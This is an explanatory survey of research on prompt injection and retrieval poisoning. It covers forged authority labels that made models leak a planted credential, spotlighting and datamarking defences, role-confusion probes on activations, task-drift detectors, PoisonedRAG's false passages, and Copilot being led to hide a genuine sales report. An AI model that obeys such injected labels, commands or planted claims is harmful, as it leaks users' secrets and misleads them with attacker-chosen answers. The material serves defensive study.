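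A language model performs the same kind of computation on every token, whichever slot of the prompt template the token fills. A parameterised database query has similar-looking placeholders, but the database still treats a value such as a surname as data after inserting it. Removing forged tags keeps a document from escaping its slot, but doesn't give the tokens inside it this separate treatment. A role tag is closer to a comment in a database command requesting that the next few words be treated as a surname.

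David C concludes that prompt injection may well never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He writes that marking outside text, even just by putting it inside XML tags (labels that open and close a stretch of text), can make attacks harder. But he regards such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. This seems right for standard models, though it does not rule out a different architecture that takes each token's role as an input.

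He also expects a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection if developers ignore prompt injection as they build language models into most applications. SQL injection was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of data leaks.

### Documents that imitate the system's own labels

Prompts often contain labels that indicate how the model should treat a passage, such as a label marking it as verified by the system. The software writes these labels in ordinary words, so the author of a document can write them too. In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, a single-author preprint from June, Zhu (2026) tested what happens when a document contains imitations of these labels.

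The test documents contained a made-up login credential, and the system prompt told the model never to reveal exact values. The user's task conflicted with this rule, typically by asking for an exact copy of a configuration line. In the attack, labels in the document described it as official or verified, or its contents as cleared for quotation. The labels contained no instructions. Zhu compared them with conventional injections that commanded the model to ignore its policy, usually with 200 trials per condition. The table shows the average share of trials in which the model revealed all or part of the credential.

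| Model | Labels only | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Some of the models with the highest rates revealed the credential most of the time without any attack, so their rates are weaker evidence of the attack's effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives clearer evidence, since it almost never revealed the credential unless a document contained the labels or commands. Zhu also tested different kinds of label on Qwen, which revealed the credential in 68 per cent of trials with no label, 91.5 per cent with a label permitting disclosure, 69 per cent with a nonsense label and 67 per cent with a label forbidding quotation. The meaning of the label therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

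Labels are also harder to detect than commands. When Zhu used DeepSeek as a detector, it flagged 73 per cent of the commands but only 2 per cent of the labels. Gemini flagged all the commands and 68 per cent of the labels.

Another test placed the same claim of authority in either the system text or the document. Gemini revealed the credential in 87 per cent of trials when the claim was in the system text, but never when it was in the document. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed it in 15 and 25 per cent of trials, respectively. The tokens differed between the two placements, but only Gemini responded to the difference as a developer would want. Its result needs some caution because, in a test with a standard retrieval framework, Gemini revealed nothing in response to the fake labels, but a rerun gave rates of 22.5 and 29 per cent.

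This attack would be harder for an outsider who can only send email than it was in Zhu's tests, where the label was in the same document as the secret, as it might be on a wiki page that several people can edit. The outsider's email would be a separate chunk from any message containing a password. DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest rate was 47 per cent with a hybrid search but 3 per cent with a keyword search over paragraphs, which Zhu suggests is because chunking had separated the label from the secret. The models were also more likely to withhold the credential when the user wanted only a summary.

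### Delimiters and spotlighting

A model may overlook a tag at the start of a document, so developers can try marking the text more conspicuously. Hines and colleagues called this spotlighting and tested three versions on OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023.

Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a format such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols that capable models can decode. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

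The researchers wrote 1,000 documents with variations on a simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the answer completely. The table shows how two words of the HR policy would look under each method, and the attack success rate on summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | How "Send receipts" appears | Attack success rate |
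|---|---|---|
| No marking | `Send receipts` | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | `<<Send receipts>>` | about half as high |
| Datamarking | `Send^receipts` | 3.1% |
| Encoding (base64) | `U2VuZCByZWNlaXB0cw==` | 0.0% |

A warning in the system prompt without any marking had almost no effect on this model. In document question answering, which is closer to what an email assistant does, attacks still succeeded against datamarking 8 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 per cent on GPT-4. The abstract's claim that the success rate falls below 2 per cent is therefore true of encoding, but not of datamarking on every model.

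Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding did little harm to GPT-4's performance but badly damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's, because that model made decoding mistakes.

The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, but they considered what an attacker who knew the system prompt could do. They advised against delimiting because such an attacker can write the closing symbol. For datamarking, they suggested choosing a new random marker for every request and inserting it at random places. A marker of k symbols from a set of N has Nᵏ possible values, so five symbols from a set of 30 give about 24 million. Like removing reserved tokens, randomizing the marker stops an attacker from forging the boundary, but the model may still follow instructions in the retrieved text.

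Hines and colleagues compared the problem to the early telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Hackers imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. Using frequencies outside the range of speech prevented accidental interference, but only a separate channel for the control signals stopped deliberate imitation. The researchers likened spotlighting to the separate frequencies and saw no straightforward way to give current models a separate channel. They also said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works.

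In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers partly explain why this method works. They inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of retrieved emails, and added a matching warning to the system instructions. They found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the malicious instruction. If a marker cuts "subject" in two, the model looks up embeddings for two fragments instead of for the word's usual token. The model could still summarise the text reasonably well, but was less likely to recognise an instruction in it. Showing the model where the text came from seems to have helped much less. Because the defence relied on splitting tokens, the researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some other languages.

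Microsoft has continued to cite the below 2 per cent figure on its Azure AI Foundry blog. Zhu's more recent results suggest that marking still helps, at least against fixed attacks. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a general warning cut the average disclosure rate from 20.7 to 13.2 per cent, and spotlighting-style delimiting cut it to 4 per cent. An explicit statement in the prompt that labels inside documents are data and can't change the system's policy cut it to 0.2 per cent.

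Other models responded differently. On Qwen, a general warning raised the average rate from 85 to 94 per cent, possibly because it drew attention to the credential. The explicit statement about labels worked better. In a test with hybrid search, where the worst label had reached 98 per cent, it left the rate at 20.5 per cent. On GLM-4.7, the same statement left the rate at 91.5 per cent.

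## How models judge where a piece of text came from

Role tags let a model treat a retrieved email differently from the user's question, but they don't guarantee that it will. The most direct test is to move a sentence from one part of the prompt to another and see whether the model's response changes.

### A test with harmless instructions

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) used this method to measure instruction-data separation, which is a model's ability to follow text given as instructions and only process text given as data. In one example, the model is asked to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch. The researchers added an unrelated question, asking what a group of crows is called, either next to the task or inside the paragraph. A model with good separation answers the question when it is next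 to the task, but treats it as more text to classify when it is inside the paragraph.

A group of crows is called a "murder", a word very unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis. Software can therefore check whether the model carried out the extra instruction by searching the output for that word, which the researchers call a witness.

Formally, let s be the task, d the data and x the extra instruction, and let g(s, d) be the probability distribution of the model's outputs. The separation score is

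sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much two distributions differ and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and extra instruction. A model that simply joined its instructions and data into one text would score zero, because both versions would be the same sequence of tokens.

Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, so in practice the researchers count witnesses:

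separation = (cases with the witness only when x is in the instructions) / (cases with the witness when x is in the instructions)

They also report utility, the share of all cases in which the witness appears when x is in the instructions. Suppose that in 100 cases a model carries out the extra instruction, x, 80 times when x is in the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 cases it also does so when x is in the data. Its separation is 20/80, or 25 per cent, and its utility is 80 per cent. A second model carries out x in 40 cases when x is in the instructions, and in 10 of those 40 it also does so when x is in the data. Its separation is 30/40, or 75 per cent, but its utility is 40 per cent. The second model scores higher on separation partly because it follows fewer instructions, so the two numbers need to be read together.

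The full dataset has 9,160 cases. The table gives results for six of the nine models tested, all from 2023 and 2024. The last two columns give results after the researchers chose the best of several prompt templates for each model. GPT-4's template put labels around the task and the data, and included an instruction to follow only the task.

| Model | Separation | Utility | Separation, best prompt | Utility, best prompt |
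|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 86.0% | 49.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 83.3% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 92.4% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 84.8% | 30.8% | 86.2% |

Without a special prompt, no model scored above 73.2 per cent, and larger or newer models did no better than smaller or older models in the same family. The researchers suggest that weaker models have trouble doing two tasks at once and drop the extra one, while stronger models do both.

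GPT-4 improved greatly, but it had helped write the dataset, which the researchers say may have given it an unfair advantage. At 95.3 per cent separation, it still carried out roughly 400 instructions that it should only have processed. Fine-tuning raised the seven open models' average separation to 95.5 per cent, but their average utility fell from 67.8 to 50 per cent.

The scores without a special prompt probably make the models look worse than they are. The test uses the system prompt for instructions and the user message for data, but developers train models to do what users ask. A user who pastes in a paragraph ending with a question about crows may well want an answer. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge this problem. However, the test is fairly realistic for the assistants that put retrieved text in a user message, as the expenses template in the previous section does.

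In 2025, Zverev and colleagues ran the same test on newer open models, including Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to evaluate ASIDE, their proposed architecture change. Every model scored lower in its conventional version than with ASIDE. For Mistral 7B the gap was 44.1 points, so the conventional version scored below 56 per cent, even though its prompt marked the data and described it as data. None of these models had more than 13 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

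These tests only show what models do. A model that answers the question about crows when the question is in the data may have no internal record of where it came from, or may have a record that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which is true.

### Reading roles from a model's activations

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. These combine information about the token with information that attention has brought in from earlier positions. If the model tracks roles, a word in a user message should have somewhat different activations from the same word in a tool message.

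Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this difference using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. For a token with activations h, the probe calculates the probability of each role r as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The sum runs over all the roles. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constants b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

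To train their probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write before their answer). Because the words were identical under all five tags, the probe could only distinguish the roles by the tags' effect on the activations. In ordinary conversations, text under user tags usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could score highly by recognising questions and requests without using the tags.

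The researchers excluded the activations of the tags and added filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role. They call the probability that the probe assigns to the user role "Userness", and use similar names for the other roles.

Probes were accepted only if they could identify the tags around passages left out of training. The probes passed this check, which means that the tags leave a trace in the activations of the words that follow them, and that a simple classifier can detect it, at least when the text is neutral in style.

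The researchers then applied the probes to text with a distinctive style. In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent on the chain-of-thought role. It still averaged 83 per cent after the researchers removed all the tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning again averaged 85 per cent, and its Userness was 2 per cent.

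A larger test resembled a prompt injection more closely. The researchers took 200 conversations with user messages written by people and wrapped everything in tool tags. If the tags determined the role, the Userness of the user messages should have fallen to nearly zero and their Toolness risen to nearly 100 per cent.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, user tags | Toolness, tool tags |
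|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

Text written in a user's style but placed in tool tags still registered as 76 to 88 per cent user text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, in which the model internally treats text as coming from the source it imitates rather than the source named in its tag. They conclude that tags and style feed into the same internal representation of role, and that style has the larger effect when the two conflict.

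Changing the tags still lowered Userness by 3 to 12 points and raised Toolness by 6 to 15 points. The paper's appendix calls the tags "weak offsets" to style. An email assistant faces a similar conflict when an outsider's email contains a sentence that sounds like a request from the employee.

It is hard to infer from these numbers what the model represents about a text's source. The probe learned the user direction from text in which only the tags varied, but it adds up everything that moves the activations in that direction. A high Userness shows that style pushes the activations the same way as a user tag does. The model could also carry information about the true tag in some other direction, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. A differently trained probe might pick out user-style text that is really in a tool message. Ye and colleagues say they assume that roles correspond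 to directions, and they defend this mainly by showing that the probe's readings predict behaviour.

Models also judge where text came from by its position. The researchers removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. gpt-oss-20b registered this prompt as only 5 per cent system text, but registered untagged text near the start as nearly 100 per cent. An attacker whose email comes well after the developer's instructions gains little from this, but it may help explain why the later parts of long system prompts tend to have less influence.

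### Measured confusion and success

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion predicts whether a model will obey an injected command. They gave gpt-oss-20b a command-line tool and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of login details to an outside server. They kept the command the same but put it in 212 different wrappers. Some stated in plain English that the text came from the user or from a tool. Others copied the message formats of other models, and 30 made no claim about the text's source.

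They then measured the Userness of the command's tokens, excluding the wrapper. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of all wrappers but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness. An ordinary written claim about the command's source affected the same internal measurement as a genuine user tag.

Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent in the band with the lowest Userness to 70 per cent in the band with the highest. The probe measured Userness before the model had written anything in response to the page.

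Perhaps wrappers that mention the user are just better attacks for some other reason. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from Userness and from the role the wrapper claimed:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the wrapper claims "user") − 0.64 (if it claims "tool")

For wrappers that label the text as the assistant's, the last two terms do not apply, and the predicted success rate rises from about 17 per cent at a Userness of 0.1 to about 70 per cent at 0.5. Userness therefore predicts success even among wrappers that label the text with the same role.

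The regression also shows that Userness doesn't fully explain the success rate. At a Userness of 0.5, the equation predicts a success rate of 84 per cent for wrappers that attribute the text to the user, and 55 per cent for those that attribute it to a tool. Either the probe misses part of how the model represents the source, or the attribution also affects the success rate in some other way.

The experiment has two further weaknesses. The researchers changed the text around the command rather than editing the activations directly, so that text could have affected Userness and success separately. They also ran all 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack.

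The paper's other main experiment used text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for going along with a harmful request. This worked far more often than conventional attacks, and absurd arguments did about as well as plausible ones. Rewriting the same arguments in ordinary prose reduced the average success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. Because the content stayed the same, this is good evidence that style itself makes a difference. The result is also easier to interpret than that of the wrapper experiment, because the style changed within the planted text rather than around it.

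### Why most ordinary injections failed

In another test, Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection, a fake user command to send out secrets, in each of 100 web pages. Most models obeyed it 0 to 2 per cent of the time, but gpt-oss-20b obeyed it 26 per cent of the time. The user's request had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, which may have helped. Even so, the low rates suggest that most models have some means of telling sources apart.

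Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for why a model doesn't follow an injected command. The first, which they call role perception, is that the model recognizes that the command is in tool output and therefore ignores it, however it is worded. The second, attack memorization, is that the model's training included many requests for secret files, and it learned to refuse them, whoever makes them. Role perception should also protect against new attacks, while memorization only protects against attacks that resemble old ones.

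The researchers think memorization explains models' nearly perfect scores on prompt-injection benchmarks. They cite other studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time against models with such scores, and evidence that models detect injections through shallow cues such as particular words. In the researchers' own agent test, adding forged reasoning raised the attack success rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model, even though the text still arrived in a tool message. A model that reliably used the message's tag to identify the source would have ignored the forged reasoning too.

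Memorization also causes problems for the user. For example, a model could learn to treat any request to list recent subject lines as suspicious. It would then ignore the outsider's email, but it would also distrust an employee who wanted the list for herself. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the planted instruction was to do things that users often want, so there may have been no pattern to memorize.

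Alternatively, models may use the tags as one clue among several. A tag could then be enough for a model to recognize a weak imitation of a user, but not a strong one. This would fit both the low success rate of ordinary injections and the higher rate for forged reasoning. It also fits the probe results, in which tool tags had a small but consistent effect.

The separation test provides some evidence for this view. It uses harmless questions, such as one about crows, so a model can't resist them by recognising an attack. With the best prompt, GPT-4 usually answered these questions when they were in the instructions and ignored them when they were in the data. It must have used some cue to where the question was, though this could have been the labels in the prompt rather than the role tags. Zhu found that Gemini responded to a claim of authority in the system text but not to the same claim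 in a document, which is also some evidence for this view.

A better test of the explanations would put the same unfamiliar but harmless command in a user message and in a tool message, and vary how much it sounds like something a user wrote. A model that relies on memorized attacks should respond the same way in both places, while one that uses the tags should obey more often when the command is in the user message.

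On present evidence, memorization probably explains much of the resistance to well-known attacks. Still, models have some way of telling sources apart. They receive tags, the tags change their activations, and some models respond differently to identical text in different places. But nothing guarantees that the tag will outweigh everything an attacker can write.

### Detecting an injected task from activations

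Models may also register an injected instruction without any sign of it in their answers. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) tried to detect this. They define "task drift" as any departure from the user's instructions caused by outside text, even if the new task is harmless.

Their method reads the model's activations twice. The first reading, Act(user's task), comes after the model has processed only the user's request. Another, Act(user's task + document), comes after it has also processed the retrieved text. Both use the activations at the last token, and the detector works on the difference between them:

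Δ = Act(user's task + document) − Act(user's task)

The researchers made their training examples by inserting extra tasks into some paragraphs from question-answering datasets and leaving others clean. They then trained a linear classifier that used Δ to distinguish the two kinds of document. The training data contained no actual attacks, but the test set included malicious instructions and attempts to bypass models' safeguards.

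The classifier's AUC was at least 0.99 at its best layer on six open models with 3.8 billion to about 70 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One of the harder tests compared documents that contained the same questions. The poisoned version addressed the question to the model as a direct request, while the clean version worked it naturally into the text with phrasing like "you may be wondering". On the smallest model, the classifier barely separated the two versions at early layers, with AUCs of about 0.6, but reached 0.99 or more at later layers. It was therefore detecting more than the topic or the presence of a question.

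In another test, the researchers measured how far a document moved the model's activations from their starting point. Injected tasks moved the activations about as far when the model ignored the task as when it carried it out. So an injected instruction often affects the model's activations even when the answer shows no sign of it.

The experiment doesn't test whether the model's activations encode where an instruction came from, so it can't show that the model has this information and fails to use it. It compares documents that contain an instruction with documents that don't, and both kinds always come from outside. The classifier never has to distinguish an instruction in a document from the same instruction typed by the user. The document is already identified in the software, which uses this to determine when to take the two readings. If the user added a second request at that point,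 the activations might well shift in a similar way. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise running the check only when third-party text comes in, and say it is still unclear what the activations capture.

One of their experiments suggests that the signal depends on context as well as wording. They asked Mixtral, an open model, to summarise 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions that the model should not follow when summarising. On a scale where clean documents averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57, the conversations averaged 1.15 when the prompt only mentioned that the text was a conversation. The average fell to 0.54 when the prompt strongly emphasised ignoring any instructions in the text, so the prompt had evidently changed how the model processed them.

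In their work on ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts designed to rule out simple shortcuts such as typical words. In the conventional versions of the model, the probes could reliably tell the two apart after several layers, so the activations contained information about which part of the prompt a token was in.

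The researchers also looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to text being an instruction. In the conventional version, this direction was active on 12 per cent of all data tokens and 39 per cent of the tokens in injected instructions. They count these activations as errors, but injected instructions are worded as instructions, so the direction may just reflect the wording. Either way, a model can contain usable information about a token's place in the prompt and still process many injected tokens much as it processes instructions, so these models don't seem to use that information reliably.

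### How far the results extend

Developers could use this information to detect attacks even if the model doesn't use it well. Abdelnabi and colleagues' classifier performed less well on a private dataset that included long documents and synthetic emails. Its AUC there was 0.934, rising to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. A detector with a high AUC can still raise an inconvenient number of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean chunks and the assistant retrieved five for each question, about one question in 20 would raise a false alarm.

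The researchers tried two adaptive attacks. One told the model to lie about its new instructions, and the other presented the injected task as a step towards the user's task. The detector caught both. The researchers expect that long injections could weaken the signal, though an attacker whose text has to be retrieved may have limited room for them.

Role probes have so far been less accurate as detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained new ones on more recent Qwen and Gemma models, again using identical text under different tags. It measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text, and reported AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory. The untrusted text was in user messages, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Userness would reveal an injection in a tool message.

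Ye and colleagues trained probes on four open models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could not do this for closed models such as GPT-5, because probes need access to a model's activations, which companies do not give to outsiders. Their only evidence on those models is how often attacks succeeded. Google, OpenAI and other vendors could investigate on their own systems whether the largest current models represent sources more reliably.

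## Why assistants believe what retrieved documents say

The outsider's email gives a wrong address for receipts but contains no instruction, so even a model that perfectly separates instructions from data could repeat the address. The employee asked how to claim expenses, and the model can only answer by repeating what some document claims. If the email is the only retrieved text with an address, the model would pass that address on even while treating the email purely as data.

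Trusting a document can mean obeying its instructions or accepting its claims, that is, using them in an answer as if they were true. Developers try to stop models from obeying documents, but they want models to accept the claims, since that is the point of retrieving documents.

### How developers encourage it

Prompts for RAG usually contain a grounding instruction, which tells the model to base its answer on the retrieved passages. The experiments in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used one that tells the model to answer from the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. This is sensible for a question about a company's expenses policy, because it discourages the model from guessing based on how other companies handle receipts. But the instruction doesn't tell the model to consider whether the passages are true.

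Evaluation also rewards reliance on the passages. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) mentions evaluation frameworks in which a language model grades a RAG system's answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved passages support them. An answer that gives the outsider's address would score well, because the outsider's email supports it. A faithful answer can still be wrong, for example if it repeats the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which appears in a sample passage in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

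Some methods build the same preference into the model or its output. Self-RAG trains a model to grade its own answers, partly on whether the retrieved passages support them. Context-aware decoding, which needs no training, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages, then boosts the tokens that the passages made more likely. This reduces invented answers when the passages are accurate, but Chen and colleagues point out that relying more on them can be wrong when the passages are false.

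### When a document contradicts the model's training

To test how readily models accept a document's claims, researchers create knowledge conflicts, in which the document gives a different answer from the one the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the false documents. The earlier study replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name, while the later one used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The studies also used different generations of models, which may explain some of the gap. An attacker who writes a whole email can easily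 make all of it fit the false claim.

Wu and colleagues tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug dosages, sports records and recent news. They asked each question without a document, then again with a document whose answer they had changed by varying amounts. The table covers the cases in which either the model or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer when its own was right | Adopted the document's right answer when its own was wrong |
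|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

A model that ignored every document would score perfectly in the first column but gain nothing from the documents. Claude Opus adopted wrong answers about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted corrections just as often, so a model can get better at resisting false information without rejecting more accurate information.

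The models were less likely to adopt an answer that was far from their own. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document's false figure of 45 mg but rejected one of 300 mg. Models also deferred to the document more often when they assigned a low probability to their own answer. Neither tendency helps much with the receipts address, because it looks like any other address and the model has no confident answer of its own to compare it with.

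More recent models can be just as deferential. Jeripity Venkata put a one-sentence false claim before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the claim 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. When the model had answered the question before seeing the claim, the rate fell to 85.1 per cent for Claude and 84.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. Models were also less likely to follow the claim on well-known subjects.

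The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. All five models he tested followed the claim almost every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they followed the claim between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

These rates probably overstate how often the same models would accept a false claim from one of several search results. The false claim was in the user's message, unlabeled and right before the question, so a model might reasonably have treated it as something the user wanted it to assume. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

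How often a fact changes may matter too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that models were harder to persuade about changeable or disputed facts, and that these traits predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata, who tested mostly stable facts, found instead that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not.

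Chen and colleagues took longer passages from three standard datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash insert errors such as swapped names and shifted dates. Given these passages, the same model answered 63.0 per cent of 2,250 questions correctly. Without any passages it answered 44.7 per cent correctly, so the altered passages must have contained useful information. Telling the model to override passages that conflicted with established facts raised its accuracy to 73.5 per cent. In a deliberately harsh test with passages that asserted common misconceptions, standard RAG answered only 15.0 per cent of questions correctly.

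The researchers' own method scored 78.1 per cent, better than the simple warning. It has the model write the answer the passages imply, then its own answer, and compare them. If they differ, the model identifies the claim responsible and checks it against established history or science before deciding. Most of the gain over the warning came from cases involving swapped names and logical contradictions.

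This can't work for the receipts address, because the model has no answer of its own to write down. At best it would guess, and a guess is a poor reason to reject a document. All these experiments use questions about public facts that a model could have learned in training, so they probably underestimate how readily assistants accept false claims about a company's internal affairs.

### PoisonedRAG

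Zou and colleagues, who presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how many false passages an attacker needs to control the answer to a chosen question. A planted text p has to meet the two conditions described earlier, which are that the retriever returns it and that it misleads the model. For a question q, a document store D and the attacker's chosen answer a, they are

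p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p})  and  M(q, p) = a

R returns the top K passages, and M(q, p) is the model's answer when given only passage p. The researchers reasoned that a text persuasive enough to work alone is more likely to work alongside others.

PoisonedRAG builds each planted text from two parts. The first part gets the text retrieved, and when the attacker has no access to the retriever, it is the question itself. The second part is a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. GPT-4 wrote this passage and was asked again if it didn't work, which took fewer than three attempts on average. One passage reported that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI, and contained no instruction.

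The researchers planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in each of three collections, which had between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine texts. The system retrieved five passages per question. With PaLM 2, a Google model, it gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three collections. The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any answer containing the attacker's words, including one that attributed the false claim to "an alternate universe". Checking by hand lowered GPT-4's rate on one collection from 97 to 92 per cent.

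The collection's size matters less than it seems from these figures, because nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. The researchers also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, and those results are more informative about a mailbox with only one malicious email.

| Collection | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
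| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A single false passage among five still determined the answer about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. The models Zou and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones might resist false claims about well-known people more often.

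They also compared false passages with planted instructions that told the assistant to give the same false answer. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the false passages 97 per cent, but the retriever had also returned the instructions less often. On HotpotQA, it returned both almost every time, and the instructions succeeded 93 per cent of the time and the false passages 99 per cent. The false passages were therefore at least as effective as the instructions.

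More elaborate RAG systems resisted the attack only somewhat better. It still succeeded 73 to 87 per cent of the time against Self-RAG and against a system that checks retrieved passages for quality, including relevance, before using them. The planted passages passed such checks because they were relevant.

### False reports in a company's files

In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker mostly targeted public facts. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The attacker is an employee who can share a file with colleagues but has no access to their other files. In the main example, a saleswoman at an invented company shares a false report of falling sales that contradicts her manager's genuine one.

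The false report alone did not work because Copilot presented both reports with links, and the sales director could see that they disagreed. The attack succeeded when the researchers added a sentence claiming that the false report took precedence and that no other document should be cited, which led Copilot to leave out the genuine report. A further instruction made it omit the citation as well. Copilot also kept using a deleted report for a while, with a link that no longer worked.

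Some of the printed responses combine figures from both reports or credit the wrong author, so they are better read as illustrations than as exact transcripts. The failed attempt is still encouraging because the assistant reported the disagreement without any special defence.

The sentence that made the attack work contains both a claim and an instruction. A model with better instruction-data separation could ignore the instruction to cite nothing else, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the claim that this report replaces the others. Honest documents commonly make such claims. If HR issues an expenses policy stating that it replaces last year's, an assistant that ignores the statement will keep giving employees the old rates.

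### Citations, comparison and authorship

A citation lets the employee open the outsider's email and see that a stranger sent it. This can help even when no other document covers the question, but only if the employee checks, and a plausible answer about receipts gives them little reason to. The citation is correct, because the email does contain that address. If a colleague forwarded the email, the link may lead to a message from someone the employee trusts.

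Comparing documents works better when the HR policy is among the retrieved passages, because the assistant can then report that the two addresses differ. Wu and colleagues found that adding four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt a wrong answer, but also less accurate overall. Counting how many passages agree is less reliable, because an attacker can send several emails. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages per question, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time on HotpotQA.

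If the outsider's email is the only retrieved passage with an address, the assistant has no disagreement to report. This can happen if HR published its policy somewhere the assistant doesn't search, or if planted emails pushed the policy out of the top K results.

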